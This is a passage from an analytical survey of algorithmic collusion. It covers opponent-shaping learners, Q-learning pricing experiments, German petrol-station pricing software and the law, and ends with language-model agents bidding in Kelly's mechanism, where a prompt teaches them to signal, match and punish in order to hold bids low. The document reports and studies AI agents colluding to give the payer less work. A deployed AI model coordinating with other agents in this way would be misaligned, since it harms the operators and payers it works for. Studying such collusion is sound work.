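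These bidders also earned much less than they could have. In the simulation, the competitive bid is about 90 and the minimum bid is 1. If all ten had bid 1, they would have received practically the same bandwidth and earned about 0.77 on the same scale. None of the mixtures came close to that figure, even when they failed to converge.

### Why these learners miss joint restraint

None of these methods accounts for retaliation, because each treats the rivals' moves as fixed. When four contributors give 1 unit each, an extra unit is worth 18.75 at the margin and costs 1, so a gradient learner increases its contribution, and the other three do the same. This incentive to contribute more is stronger when contributions are lower.

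The trial-and-error rule by which Friedman and colleagues' students learned restraint differs from gradient learning, though the two look similar. The rule compares this round's profit with the last round's, so it includes the effect of whatever the others did in between. When everyone cuts their contributions together, the rule therefore records a gain, whereas a gradient learner calculates only the effect of its own move and raises its contribution.

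If programs that observe only their own profits experiment independently, their rivals' random moves cancel out over time and each program learns the effect of its own contribution. But if they run on the same schedule with the same random numbers, their experiments coincide, and they may learn that contributing less is more profitable. A payer therefore can't assume that simple programs will compete with each other just because each would compete against independent rivals.

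### Programs that anticipate how others learn

The convergence theorem also requires every contributor to be a no-regret learner. Suppose three of the four programs in the running example are no-regret learners, and the owner of the fourth knows it. The owner can fix that program's contribution at 41.7 units. Extra effort now brings the others less, so they settle at 13.9 units each. The fixed program earns 8.3 instead of 6.25, while each learner earns only 2.8. This kind of manipulation benefits the payer, who receives 83 units instead of 75.

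The result changes when programs learn rules for responding to one another instead of learning a single amount to give. Two contributors sharing a pool of 100 might each choose to give either 1 unit or 25. If both give 1, each earns 49, and if both give 25, each earns 25. If only one gives 25, it earns 71 and the other earns 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each contributor earns more by giving 25 whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both give 1. A program that remembers the last round can follow a rule of giving 1 for as long as its rival does.

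Researchers call it opponent shaping when a program takes account of how its own behaviour will change what its rivals learn. Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced a well-known method in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018), usually shortened to LOLA. An ordinary learner adjusts the parameters of its strategy, θ₁, to raise its payoff V₁(θ₁, θ₂) against the rival's current strategy θ₂. A LOLA learner instead raises

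V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η·∂V₂/∂θ₂)

where the added term is the rival's expected next learning step and η is its size. The learner can therefore favour a strategy that makes cooperation the more profitable lesson for its rival. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners mostly ended up defecting, whereas pairs of LOLA learners usually arrived at tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

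LOLA needs a model of the rival's strategy and learning rule, which a contributor to a real pool would rarely have. Later methods need less information. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) replaces LOLA's calculation with a simpler rule, which makes mutually beneficial actions more likely when the interaction has gone well so far. The rule also works for actions that vary continuously, as contributions to a pool do. In *Multi-agent Cooperation through Learning-aware Policy Gradients* (2025), Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues trained programs to infer from long records of past play how their rivals were learning. These programs learned to exploit naive learners and to cooperate with one another.

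*Multi-agent Cooperation through In-context Co-player Inference* (2026) drops any built-in assumption about how rivals learn. Its programs trained against a varied mix of opponents, learned to adapt to each one during play, and cooperated among themselves. Developers who train a program against varied opponents simply to make it robust could produce this ability without intending to.

These papers present cooperation as a success, which it is in most social dilemmas, but in a reward pool cooperating means holding back work together at the payer's expense. Two programs that learned tit-for-tat in the example above would each earn 49 instead of 25, while the payer would receive 2 units of work instead of 50. The best-known results come from games with two players and a few actions, where restraint is easiest. In a pool with many contributors, a program that punishes one defector by contributing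 more also hurts everyone who kept to the arrangement.

### Trained agents sharing a common resource

Common-resource games involve more players and are more relevant to crowding. In *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Model of Common-pool Resource Appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Leibo and colleagues had agents gather apples in a simulated orchard. Apples grew back faster where more were left, and a patch the agents stripped completely did not recover. Each agent learned separately by deep reinforcement learning, using a neural network to estimate the value of its actions. An agent could also fire a beam that briefly removed another from the game.

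At first the agents moved aimlessly and gathered little. As they got better at finding apples, they stripped the orchard and the total harvest fell. Later they learned to use the beam to keep others away, so fewer agents gathered at the same time and the apples recovered. Where the layout allowed some agents to defend a territory, the harvest also became less equal.

In the middle stage, agents that have each learned to pursue their own reward crowd the orchard. A reward pool would not run out in the same way, because the payer refills it every round. Extra effort would instead use up the contributors' profits, and the payer would get more work from them. The orchard's collapse therefore corresponds to strong competition in a pool, which benefits the payer as long as the score measures something useful.

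The agents' use of the beam shows a risk for payers too. If two of four equal contributors shut out the other two, the remaining two see their profits rise from 6.25 to 25 each, while the payer gets 50 units instead of 75. This happens without any agreement to hold back, because the remaining two have fewer rivals. A payer that lets contributors report, block or downgrade one another may be giving them a way to shut rivals out.

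Newer agents can avoid the collapse without driving others out. Duque and colleagues tested their shaping method in a similar orchard game with several players, and their agents left more of the apples to regrow than agents trained by a standard method. This suggests that learned restraint can extend beyond pairs, although the orchard makes restraint easier in one respect. An agent that leaves apples on the tree can itself benefit from the regrowth, whereas a contributor that holds back alone in a pool loses money to its rivals.

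The orchard and the prisoner's dilemma are still only indirect evidence about reward pools. Ben Mazziane and colleagues knew of only a few studies of Kelly's mechanism as a repeated game, and none of the bidders in their own simulations could learn to punish a rival. Q-learning programs can learn to punish if they keep a record of the previous round, and economists have tested them extensively as price-setting sellers.

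## Q-learning programs that set prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two Q-learning programs compete as sellers in a simulated market. The programs came to earn most of the profit a cartel would have made, although they could not communicate and knew nothing about the market beforehand. Researchers still disagree about whether such programs collude or only fail to learn to compete.

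### The experiment

Each program sold one product, which cost 1 per unit to make. The two products were similar but not identical, and customers could also choose to buy neither. If the sellers charged p₁ and p₂, the first one sold

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

A seller that cut its price took some, but not all, of its rival's customers. In the competitive outcome both sellers charge about 1.47, while a cartel would charge about 1.93. The programs chose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97.

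Each program remembered only the two prices from the previous round. That gave it 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations with 15 possible prices in each, so it had 3,375 values to estimate. After each round it revised one of them, the value of the price it had just charged in the situation it had just been in:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[profit + δ·(highest Q in the next situation)]

The learning rate α was 0.15 in the main experiment and the discount factor δ was 0.95. Suppose a program's estimate for some price is 6.00. It charges that price, earns 0.32 and arrives in a situation where its highest estimate for any price is 6.20. The bracket is then 0.32 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.21, so the estimate rises from 6.00 to 6.03. The steps are small because a program that learned faster would overwrite what it had learned earlier.

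At first the programs picked prices at random. The probability of a random price then fell as e^(−βt), where t is the number of rounds played and β was 0.000004, so the probability was 37% after 250,000 rounds and 2% after a million. Calvano and colleagues stopped a session once neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds, and they ran 1,000 sessions for each choice of settings.

They measured the result by the profit gain,

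Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 for full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. The average was 85% in the main experiment and between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of α and β. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When one seller's cost was a quarter of the other's, the gain was still 71%. The most effective disruption was a seller that entered and left the market at random, which brought the gain below 60%.

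The high prices seem to have depended on memory and patience. Programs without memory earned only slightly more than the competitive profit, and the gain fell to 16% when δ was 0.35. Part of the remaining gain comes from the coarse price list, since rounding the competitive price up to the next listed price produces a gain of 12%.

### Forced price cuts

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a program might not have learned that undercutting would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore took programs that had finished learning, forced one of them to cut its price for a single round, and then observed how both programs set prices using their learned strategies.

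After one program was forced to cut its price, the other usually cut its own in the next round. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program dropped its price to about 1.54 on average, however large the forced cut had been. Prices then climbed back, in most cases reaching their old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3% to 4% on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

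Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned a reward-punishment scheme. They pointed out that after a small forced cut, both prices fell further before recovering. One would expect this from a punishment, but not from prices drifting back to their resting point. No pair of programs learned a grim trigger, which punishes a price cut permanently. The programs kept trying random prices during training, so any arrangement with permanent punishment would soon have broken down.

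### Taking turns and choosing quantities

Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, let the two programs take turns, so that each saw the other's current price before setting its own. The products were identical, and the cheaper seller served the whole market. With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended with both programs earning more than the competitive benchmark and neither able to do better against the other's strategy. In 241 of those runs, the programs charged the full cartel price. Forcing one program to cut its price in these runs set off a short price war that left that program worse off.

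With 25 possible prices, almost no run ended in such an equilibrium. The programs usually undercut each other in small steps until one of them jumped back to a high price and the cycle began again. The same program always made the jump and the other took advantage of it, but average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark.

The earliest experiment, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak's *Q-Learning Agents in a Cournot Oligopoly Model* (2008), most resembles a reward pool because its programs chose quantities. Calvano and colleagues report that these programs produced less than the competitive quantity. But programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profit produced even less, and they could not have been limiting output to avoid later punishment. Calvano and colleagues suspect that the programs had failed to learn the best strategy. A payer who receives less work for the same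 money would lose just as much from this failure as from deliberate collusion.

### High prices without any threat

A program with no memory keeps one running estimate for each action. In the two-person pool from the previous section, each contributor earns 49 if both give 1 unit and 25 if both give 25. If they differ, the one giving 25 earns 71 and the other earns 3. Let s be the fraction of rounds in which the two make the same choice, whichever choice that is. Giving 1 then appears more profitable if

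49s + 3(1 − s) > 25s + 71(1 − s)

which is true once s exceeds about 0.74. Two programs that choose independently and at random match only half the time, so each learns to give 25. If something keeps their choices in step for three rounds out of four, each learns to give 1, without knowing that the other exists.

Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, analysed learners of this kind in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they observed nothing but their own payoffs. The outcome depended on how the programs experimented:

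- Programs that use no random numbers always end up cooperating if they are identical. One well-known type, the upper-confidence-bound method, picks whichever action could plausibly turn out best, giving the benefit of the doubt to actions it has rarely tried. Two identical copies receive identical payoffs and therefore make identical choices.
- Programs that keep choosing at random in a fixed share of rounds never end up cooperating in the long run.
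- Programs whose random choices die out, as they did in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, sometimes cooperate, depending on what happened early on.

Unfortunately for a payer, the second type is the least attractive to its owner, because it keeps trying actions it has already learned are worse. The other two eventually settle on the best action in an unchanging environment. These two do not contradict Even-Dar and colleagues' proof that no-regret learners reach the competitive outcome, because their performance guarantees do not hold against a rival that is also learning.

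Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza described a related effect in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2023). Lopes de Moraes and De Losso summarise it as correlated errors in the programs' estimates in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). A Q-learning program updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken, so its other estimates can be out of date. Suppose two contributors have each been giving 1 unit and both move to 25. Each now earns 25 a round but still estimates that giving 1 would earn 49. Both may therefore go back to 1, although either would earn only 3 if it went back alone.

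It is unclear how easily small differences between programs would break this kind of coordination. Klein cites work by Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2015) in which minor changes to the payoffs stopped a simple trial-and-error rule from producing restraint. But Douglas and colleagues found that two upper-confidence-bound programs could keep cooperating even when they broke ties differently or at random.

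### An audit of the punishments

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of programs in Calvano and colleagues' market and then switched the learning off. They confirmed the original observation. After a forced price cut, prices returned to their previous pattern in 98% of pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92%. They then ran several tests of whether the response to the cut was a punishment.

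They first forced one program to raise its price to the cartel level, which helps its rival. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs the rival cut its price anyway, much as it did after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had reported this reaction earlier. The reaction doesn't rule out a punishment scheme, since a strategy can punish any departure from the usual price, but it doesn't show whether the rival was responding to a raise or an undercut.

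The return to high prices was also weak evidence. In 914 pairs, the two strategies led back to the same price or cycle from all 225 possible situations, so these pairs would have recovered from any disturbance. Even untrained strategies, which the researchers had filled in at random, returned to their starting price in 70% of trials, although they took 14 rounds on average instead of 5.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched each program with an opponent that charged a high price until the program undercut it, then punished the program forever. Of 2,048 programs, 77% undercut the opponent within four rounds and permanently lost its cooperation, so they had not learned to avoid triggering punishment in general.

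The most important test measured how much a perfectly calculating seller could earn against each program's partner. Such a seller can plan a whole sequence of prices, whereas the original test allowed only one cut followed by a return to the old strategy. The best plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average, and both programs were already playing their best response in only one pair. The apparent punishments thus deterred a single price cut but not the best plan. High prices lasted because the programs had stopped experimenting before they found such a plan.

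This is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' report that both programs were playing best responses in about half of their sessions, with an average loss of 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier figure covers only one-step improvements, but Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best response to the rival's final strategy. Differences in training explain some of the gap. Five pairs trained until their strategies stabilised, as in the original experiment, could still have gained 10.4% on average, though five pairs is a small sample.

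Klein's results suggest that the size of the problem also matters. Klein tested each program against the best possible plan, including plans that exploit the rival later, and two thirds of the runs with seven prices passed. Those programs had 49 values to estimate instead of 3,375. Programs can evidently learn strategies that are true best responses to each other when they have few enough options to explore them all thoroughly.

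### Programs that meet a stranger

The auditors also paired programs from separate training runs, still with learning switched off. Their index of collusion, which is based on prices rather than the profits Calvano and colleagues used, fell from 0.67 to 0.13. If both programs charge the same price, these values correspond to profit gains of roughly 87% and 21%. Calvano and colleagues found almost the same drop, from 85% to about 20%, when they rematched their programs. Those programs could still learn, and they recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

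So the programs had learned to coordinate with one particular partner and could not coordinate with a new one. This may not hold for simpler programs. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Eschenbaum and colleagues had earlier found that programs that remembered only their own last price kept their prices high with unfamiliar partners.

### Learning speed and the choice of settings

With typical settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is 97 years if prices change every hour. Friedman and colleagues' students learned restraint in 1,200 rounds. Prices began to rise well before the programs settled, and a firm could do some of the training in a simulation, but the rematching results suggest that this would be of limited use against an unfamiliar competitor.

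den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, examined the algorithm in detail and saw no immediate reason for alarm. The version later published in *Management Science* argues that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's own objective. A program with a discount factor of 0.95 gives a profit 100 rounds away less than 1% of the weight of a profit today, so by its own standard a cartel that starts hundreds of thousands of rounds later is worthless. The competitors must also start at the same moment with the same algorithm, the same settings and the same list of prices, although *Artificial Collusion* reports that the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried outperformed Q-learning. Firms that synchronised their software so closely would probably need an explicit agreement, which is already illegal.

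Newer algorithms have weakened the objection about speed. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic, in which one neural network estimates how profitable each price will be and another chooses prices. Each observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices, so the programs learn much faster. Within 50,000 rounds, or just under six years of hourly prices, some pairs learned to keep prices high and to punish a one-round price cut.

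But the collusion was less reliable. The average profit gain was about 30%, below Frick's 40% benchmark for random pricing. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests, which Frick interprets as evidence of mutual best responses. However, the figure had been 41% after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive, so the percentage alone is weak evidence of collusion. There is better evidence in the pairs that passed the test, where prices fell after a forced cut and then gradually recovered. Most of those pairs also passed when the cut lasted five rounds. Frick did not calculate the best possible plan against each program, so the audit's main criticism may apply here too.

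Frick also tried another modern method, proximal policy optimisation, which reached profit gains above 80% in around 5,000 rounds. The programs trained this way charged high prices whatever their rival did and had not learned any punishments. A smarter competitor could easily exploit them, but customers would still pay high prices in a market that contained only such programs.

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, studied the people who configure pricing programs and treated their choice of settings as a game. Each of two designers picked a learning rate, a rate of experimentation and a discount factor for a Q-learning program, with ten possible values for each. The programs then played 40,000 rounds, and each designer received their program's average profit, including whatever the program lost while it was learning. Carissimo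 and colleagues simulated all one million combinations of the two designers' settings.

Only one combination of settings, a discount factor of 0.22 and random prices in 28% of rounds, left neither designer with a reason to change. It led to erratic prices only slightly above the competitive level. Letting experimentation die out, as most earlier studies did, was not a best response. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that highly collusive prices require designers to coordinate their settings, and they regard that coordination as the collusive act.

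That conclusion depends on how much designers care about early losses, which matter less to a firm that can train its program cheaply in advance. The designers in this game could also choose only among versions of Q-learning. Competitors may end up with identical settings without agreeing to, for instance because they bought the same software and kept its defaults. This seems quite likely in a reward pool where contributors download a common tool to take part.

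### Auction rules and feedback

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, showed that whether a learning algorithm bids competitively can depend on the auction's rules. Two Q-learning programs without memory bid repeatedly, in multiples of 0.05, for an item worth 1 to each. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the loser's bid, they learned to bid close to 1, as theory predicts. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the average bid settled at 0.24.

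The difference arises when one program outbids the other. In a first-price auction, the winner saves money by lowering its bid until it wins by a single increment, while the loser experiments with new bids. When the two bids become equal again, they therefore tend to be low. In a second-price auction, the winner gains nothing by lowering its bid, because the bid doesn't affect what it pays.

Banchio and Skrzypacz then told the bidders in the first-price auction the lowest bid that would have won. With this information a program could work out what every possible bid would have earned and update all its estimates at once. After a rival raised its bids, the program no longer kept outdated estimates that low bids were profitable, and the bidding became highly competitive. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions to the first-price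 format.

A proportional-share pool resembles the first-price auction, since contributors bear the cost of everything they put in. If the payer publishes the total score, each contributor can calculate what it would have earned that round by contributing any other amount. Programs that use the total this way should compete harder. But a program could also use it to detect a defection and retaliate, so the effect of publishing it depends on how the contributors' programs learn.

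### What carries over to a fixed pool

Under the Cournot equivalence, prices in these experiments correspond to the pay per unit of work in a pool. Collusion hurts the payer much more than it hurts the customers in the simulated market. According to the demand formula, sellers with a profit gain of 85% sell only about 12% fewer units than competitive sellers, and even a perfect cartel would sell no more than 23% fewer.

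Since the contributors' joint profit in a pool is R − cX, a profit gain of Δ means that the payer loses exactly that fraction of the competitive contributions. If programs in a pool of 100, with a unit cost of 1, achieved the same profit gains as Calvano and colleagues' sellers, the payer would receive the following amounts:

| Contributors | Profit gain | Units received under competition | Units received with this gain |
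|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 50 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 64% | 67 | 24 |
| 4 | 56% | 75 | 33 |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, and there are two reasons to expect smaller losses. First, defection is more tempting in a pool than in Calvano and colleagues' market. Two contributors can hold their contributions near zero only if the discount factor δ is at least 0.67, while about 0.40 is enough for full collusion in that market. Even there, the programs' profits started to fall well before δ got down to 0.40. Second, random experiments disturb very low contributions more than moderate ones, because they can only push very low contributions up. Banchio and Skrzypacz give this as the reason average bids in their first-price auctions did not fall below 0.24.

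Pools also tend to have more participants than these markets. A Q-learning program that chose among 15 levels of contribution and remembered what each of ten contributors had done would need nearly nine trillion estimates. If it remembered only the total, it could not identify who had defected. The fruit pickers among the tall shrubs had the same problem. Changes in membership make coordination harder still, as the random entrant and the rematched programs did in these markets.

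Collusion through synchronised learning depends less on these conditions, because the programs don't need to remember anything or identify anyone. It could arise even among a hundred contributors, if they all had the same costs and ran identical copies of a program that uses no random numbers.

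## Pricing software at German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that profit margins rose in small local markets where every station adopted the software, but not where only some did. Their study was the first large test outside simulations of whether such software weakens competition.

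They could do this because German stations have had to report every price change to a public authority within a minute since 2013. The same rule lets a station's software detect a rival's price cut almost immediately, so it can retaliate very quickly.

### Working out who had adopted

No public record shows which stations used the software, so the economists inferred it from prices. An earlier full draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) describes the method. The study covers about 16,000 stations from 2016 to 2018 and tracks how often each station changed its price, how large the changes were and how quickly the station reacted to a nearby rival. For each measure, a statistical test compares the station's behaviour before and after every possible week and picks the week with the sharpest change.

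More than 13,000 stations had a statistically significant change in at least one measure, so a single change was weak evidence that a station had adopted the software. The economists counted a station as an adopter only if two of its three measures changed most sharply within four weeks of each other. That left 3,323 stations, more than half of which changed in the spring or summer of 2017, as the software was coming onto the market. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from about six changes a day to nine. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), the final version of the study used four measures, including reactions to oil prices and local weather, and classed about 20% of stations as adopters.

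Even before 2017, adopters were in denser areas and faced more competitors than other stations, and they may have had better managers. A comparison that ignored these differences found almost no effect on margins.

To deal with this, the economists used an instrumental variable, something that makes adoption more likely but has no other influence on a station's margins. They chose the share of the same brand's other stations that had adopted the software. Brand headquarters often subsidise new technology and train staff to use it, and they rarely do so because of conditions at one station. When this share rose by 10 percentage points, a station's chance of having adopted rose by about 6.5 points. The economists then measured how margins changed with the adoption that this share predicted.

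This method would give wrong estimates if a brand that promoted the software also changed its pricing policy in some other way. A new policy from headquarters might even look like a wave of adoptions, because the only evidence of adoption is a change in pricing. As a check, the economists used local broadband quality as a different instrument and got similar, somewhat larger estimates. But their broadband data were too coarse to compare two stations in the same postcode, and the most important result comes from postcodes with two stations.

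### Margins with one adopter and with two

The average station in the 2021 draft earned 8.3 cents a litre above the wholesale price. The table shows how adoption changed this margin, with approximate 95% ranges calculated from the draft's standard errors.

| Stations or markets | Change in margin, cents per litre | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All adopters | +0.8 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| Adopters with no competitor in their postcode | +0.3 | −0.7 to 1.3 |
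| Adopters with competitors | +0.9 | 0.5 to 1.3 |
| Two-station markets, one adopter | −0.8 | −2.4 to 0.8 |
| Two-station markets, both adopted | +3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |

If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. They gained little on average, but the range for them includes the 0.9 cents that other adopters gained, so this comparison is weak evidence on its own.

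The comparison between two-station postcodes where one station adopted and those where both did is more convincing. Margins rose by 38% where both adopted and didn't change significantly where only one did. However, both stations adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes, which is why the range is so wide.

The reported increase varies between versions. Clark and Ershov give almost 40% for markets with two or three stations, all of which adopted the software, while MSI (2024), a marketing research institute that hosted a talk by Ershov, gives 30%. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) quotes 28%, from a 2020 draft, and says the results strongly suggest that the algorithms adapted in order to collude.

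Even the higher figure is much smaller than the effects in simulations. Suppose two contributors with a unit cost of 1 share a pool of 100. In the competitive outcome, they earn 2 per unit, a margin of 1. If that margin rose by 38%, the payer would receive 42 units instead of 50. With the profit gain of Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs, the payer would receive only 7.5.

### The delay before margins rose

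Where both stations adopted pricing software, margins were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months, 1.2 cents higher in the next six and 3.9 cents higher after that. Only the last increase is statistically significant at the 95% level.

Assad and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that the programs were learning not to compete. Better forecasts of demand should have raised margins as soon as a station installed the software. If the programs had merely failed to learn how to compete, margins would have started high and fallen as the programs improved. But if the programs had to learn from experience that cutting prices is unprofitable, margins would rise slowly.

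The stations' behaviour fits this account. When both stations had adopted the software, the chance that one matched the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, and there was no such increase for price rises. A station gains few customers from a price cut if its rival matches it within minutes. The station that usually charged more became the cheaper one on about 10% of days in markets without the software and almost never where both stations used it, although that estimate is imprecise.

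Some of the extra matching may come from the method, because the economists identified adopters partly by how quickly they reacted to rivals. That wouldn't explain why stations matched cuts but not rises, or why matching kept increasing after the first year.

A more serious objection is that a year seems too short for this kind of learning. A station that changes its price nine times a day makes about 3,300 changes a year, while Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle. Frick notes that this mismatch may cast doubt on both the simulations and the field evidence, and even Frick's faster programs needed much longer than a year. Software companies say they first train their programs on historical data, which would save time, but such training may help little against an unfamiliar rival.

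People can also take a long time to coordinate. Assad and colleagues point out that vitamin cartels in the 1990s needed several years to raise their prices, and that Australian petrol companies were also slow. German station owners might have spent the first year learning to trust the software or adjusting the goals and minimum prices they gave it. One supplier says that 80% to 90% of owners keep the default settings, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule out a later update by the supplier.

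The late increase also comes from few markets. The data end in December 2018, so it reflects only markets where both stations had adopted the software by the end of 2017. An unrelated local change in 2018 could have affected some of them.

### What prices reveal without the code

No outside researcher has seen the code, and it is unclear who supplied it. A German trade magazine reported in 2017 that software from the Danish company a2i Systems was on sale to stations in Germany, and Harrington (2024) describes it as widely adopted there. But a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in the German market.

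The company has published a general description of its program. A neural network takes in the station's prices, its rivals' prices, sales, traffic and weather, and learns how they affect results. The description does not mention Q-learning or deliberate price experiments. This matters because the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1990 that programs cannot reach a collusive equilibrium if they only adapt to their rivals' past behaviour and maximise immediate profit. Assad and colleagues think such programs could still sustain high prices if they planned a sequence of prices in advance.

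A programmer might also have written a rule that matches every price cut. Shell introduced something similar in Germany in 2015, when it promised its loyalty-card holders the lowest price among the ten nearest stations. Two studies found that average petrol prices rose very quickly afterwards, so a fixed rule can weaken competition without any learning. Because prices rose so quickly in that case, a fixed rule is a less natural explanation for a rise that took a year. Removing markets with Shell stations from the 2021 analysis did not change its main findings.

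Alternatively, both stations in a market may have bought from the same supplier, whose program used data from each to set prices for the other. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub. It would be closer to an ordinary cartel than to independent learning, but the price data don't show which occurred. Clark and Ershov therefore recommend that competition authorities find out which software each station uses.

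Synchronised learning, in which programs drift towards high prices together without any threat of punishment, is also hard to rule out. The quick matching of price cuts looks like a threat, but nobody knows whether it kept prices high. To find out, researchers would need to make a station cut its price at random times and measure its profits, as they do in simulations. The German data contain no sales volumes, so they show margins per litre but not profits.

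This leaves good evidence that competition weakened where both stations adopted, and only suggestive evidence that the programs learned to collude.

### Amazon sellers and faster rivals

Pricing software can also strengthen competition. The economist Leon Musolff studied sellers on Amazon in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*. Sellers that began using repricing software cut their prices by 17%, and average market prices fell by 10%. Software companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price in the hope that rivals will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, these strategies eventually raised prices by 11%.

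People designed the resetting strategies, so the programs did not have to learn to collude. The resulting price cycles were still rare in Musolff's data, but his model predicts that they could become much more common and that average prices over a cycle would reach the monopoly level.

Prices can rise without any collusion if some sellers react faster than others. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay studied online retailers that updated their prices at different speeds. A slow seller knows that a faster rival will respond to its price before the slow seller can change it again. The slow seller therefore gains less from a low price and charges more, which allows the fast seller to charge more too. Assad and colleagues looked for this effect in Germany, but stations without the software did not earn higher margins after a rival adopted it.

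The effect need not occur in a pool. Suppose two equal contributors share 100, each unit costs 1, and one of them adjusts much faster. If the slow one gives x, the fast one's best reply brings the total to 10√x. The slow one then earns

10√x − x

which is highest at x = 25, exactly what it would give if both moved at once. The payer loses out only if the slow contributor also has higher costs. If its unit cost is 2, it gives 6 units instead of 11, and the total falls from 33 to 25.

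### The law in late 2026

In most countries, competition law prohibits rivals from charging similar high prices only if they have some kind of agreement. Clark and Ershov concluded in 2023 that a firm's independent decision to use pricing software would not break the law in most jurisdictions, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) still describes an agreement as a general requirement. The litigation over RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords, concerned landlords who shared a supplier and confidential data, so it did not resolve whether using independent programs can break the law. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out a settlement that stops RealPage from using competitors' sensitive information to set rents. The settlement received final approval in May 2026, according to MLex. Rico (2025) reported that RealPage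 paid no damages under it and did not admit wrongdoing. In a separate class action, a court approved payments of nearly $360 million to renters in November 2026, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The defendants who settled that case also denied wrongdoing. Some states were still pursuing their own claims against RealPage in September.

Recent American statutes mainly address shared software too. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. A New York law signed in October 2025 restricts landlords' use of software that combines data from several owners to recommend rents. Neither law appears to cover competitors whose separate programs learn to keep prices high. If contributors' programs independently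 learned to do less work, the payer would probably have to rely on its own contracts and payment rules.

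## Language models as bidders, sellers and code checkers

An agent built on a language model takes its goal from written instructions, so a researcher who finds collusion has to work out how much of it came from those instructions. Since late 2023, researchers have tested such agents as bidders for bandwidth, rival sellers and checkers of each other's code.

### Bidding for bandwidth

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents built on Google's Gemini Pro bid in Kelly's mechanism, which divides capacity in proportion to bids. With two agents and one unit of capacity worth 2 to each of them, an agent that bids x against a rival's bid of y earns

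2x/(x + y) − x

This is a reward pool of 2 shared by two contributors with a unit cost of 1, so the competitive bid is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. Each agent then gets half the capacity, worth 1, and keeps 0.5 after paying its bid.

In a ten-round game the agents began at 0.5, after which one cut its bid to 0.1 and the other to 0.2.

| Bids | First agent earns | Second agent earns | Operator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
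| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.57 | 1.13 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The agent that bid 0.1 got a third of the capacity and earned half as much as its rival. It kept its bid at 0.1 anyway, reasoning that 0.57 was still better than 0.50 and that the rival might now match its bid, which would give them 0.90 each. Over three successive trials, the final payoffs moved towards the most the two agents could earn jointly. An agent could still gain by defecting from this arrangement, since bidding 0.35 against a bid of 0.1 would earn it 1.21 in a single round.

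The agents did not think of this themselves. Yao and colleagues compared three prompts, which are the written instructions an agent receives:

- One prompt told each agent to maximise its profit in the current round only. The bids converged to the competitive outcome.
- Another asked for the highest total profit over all rounds and gave the profit formula but no advice. The agents experimented little and changed their actions slowly, and their behaviour depended on where they happened to start.
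- The prompt behind the low bids stated outright that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, the allocation would stay the same and costs would fall. It told the agent to signal cooperation with a very low bid, match a rival that also bid low, and punish one that took advantage.

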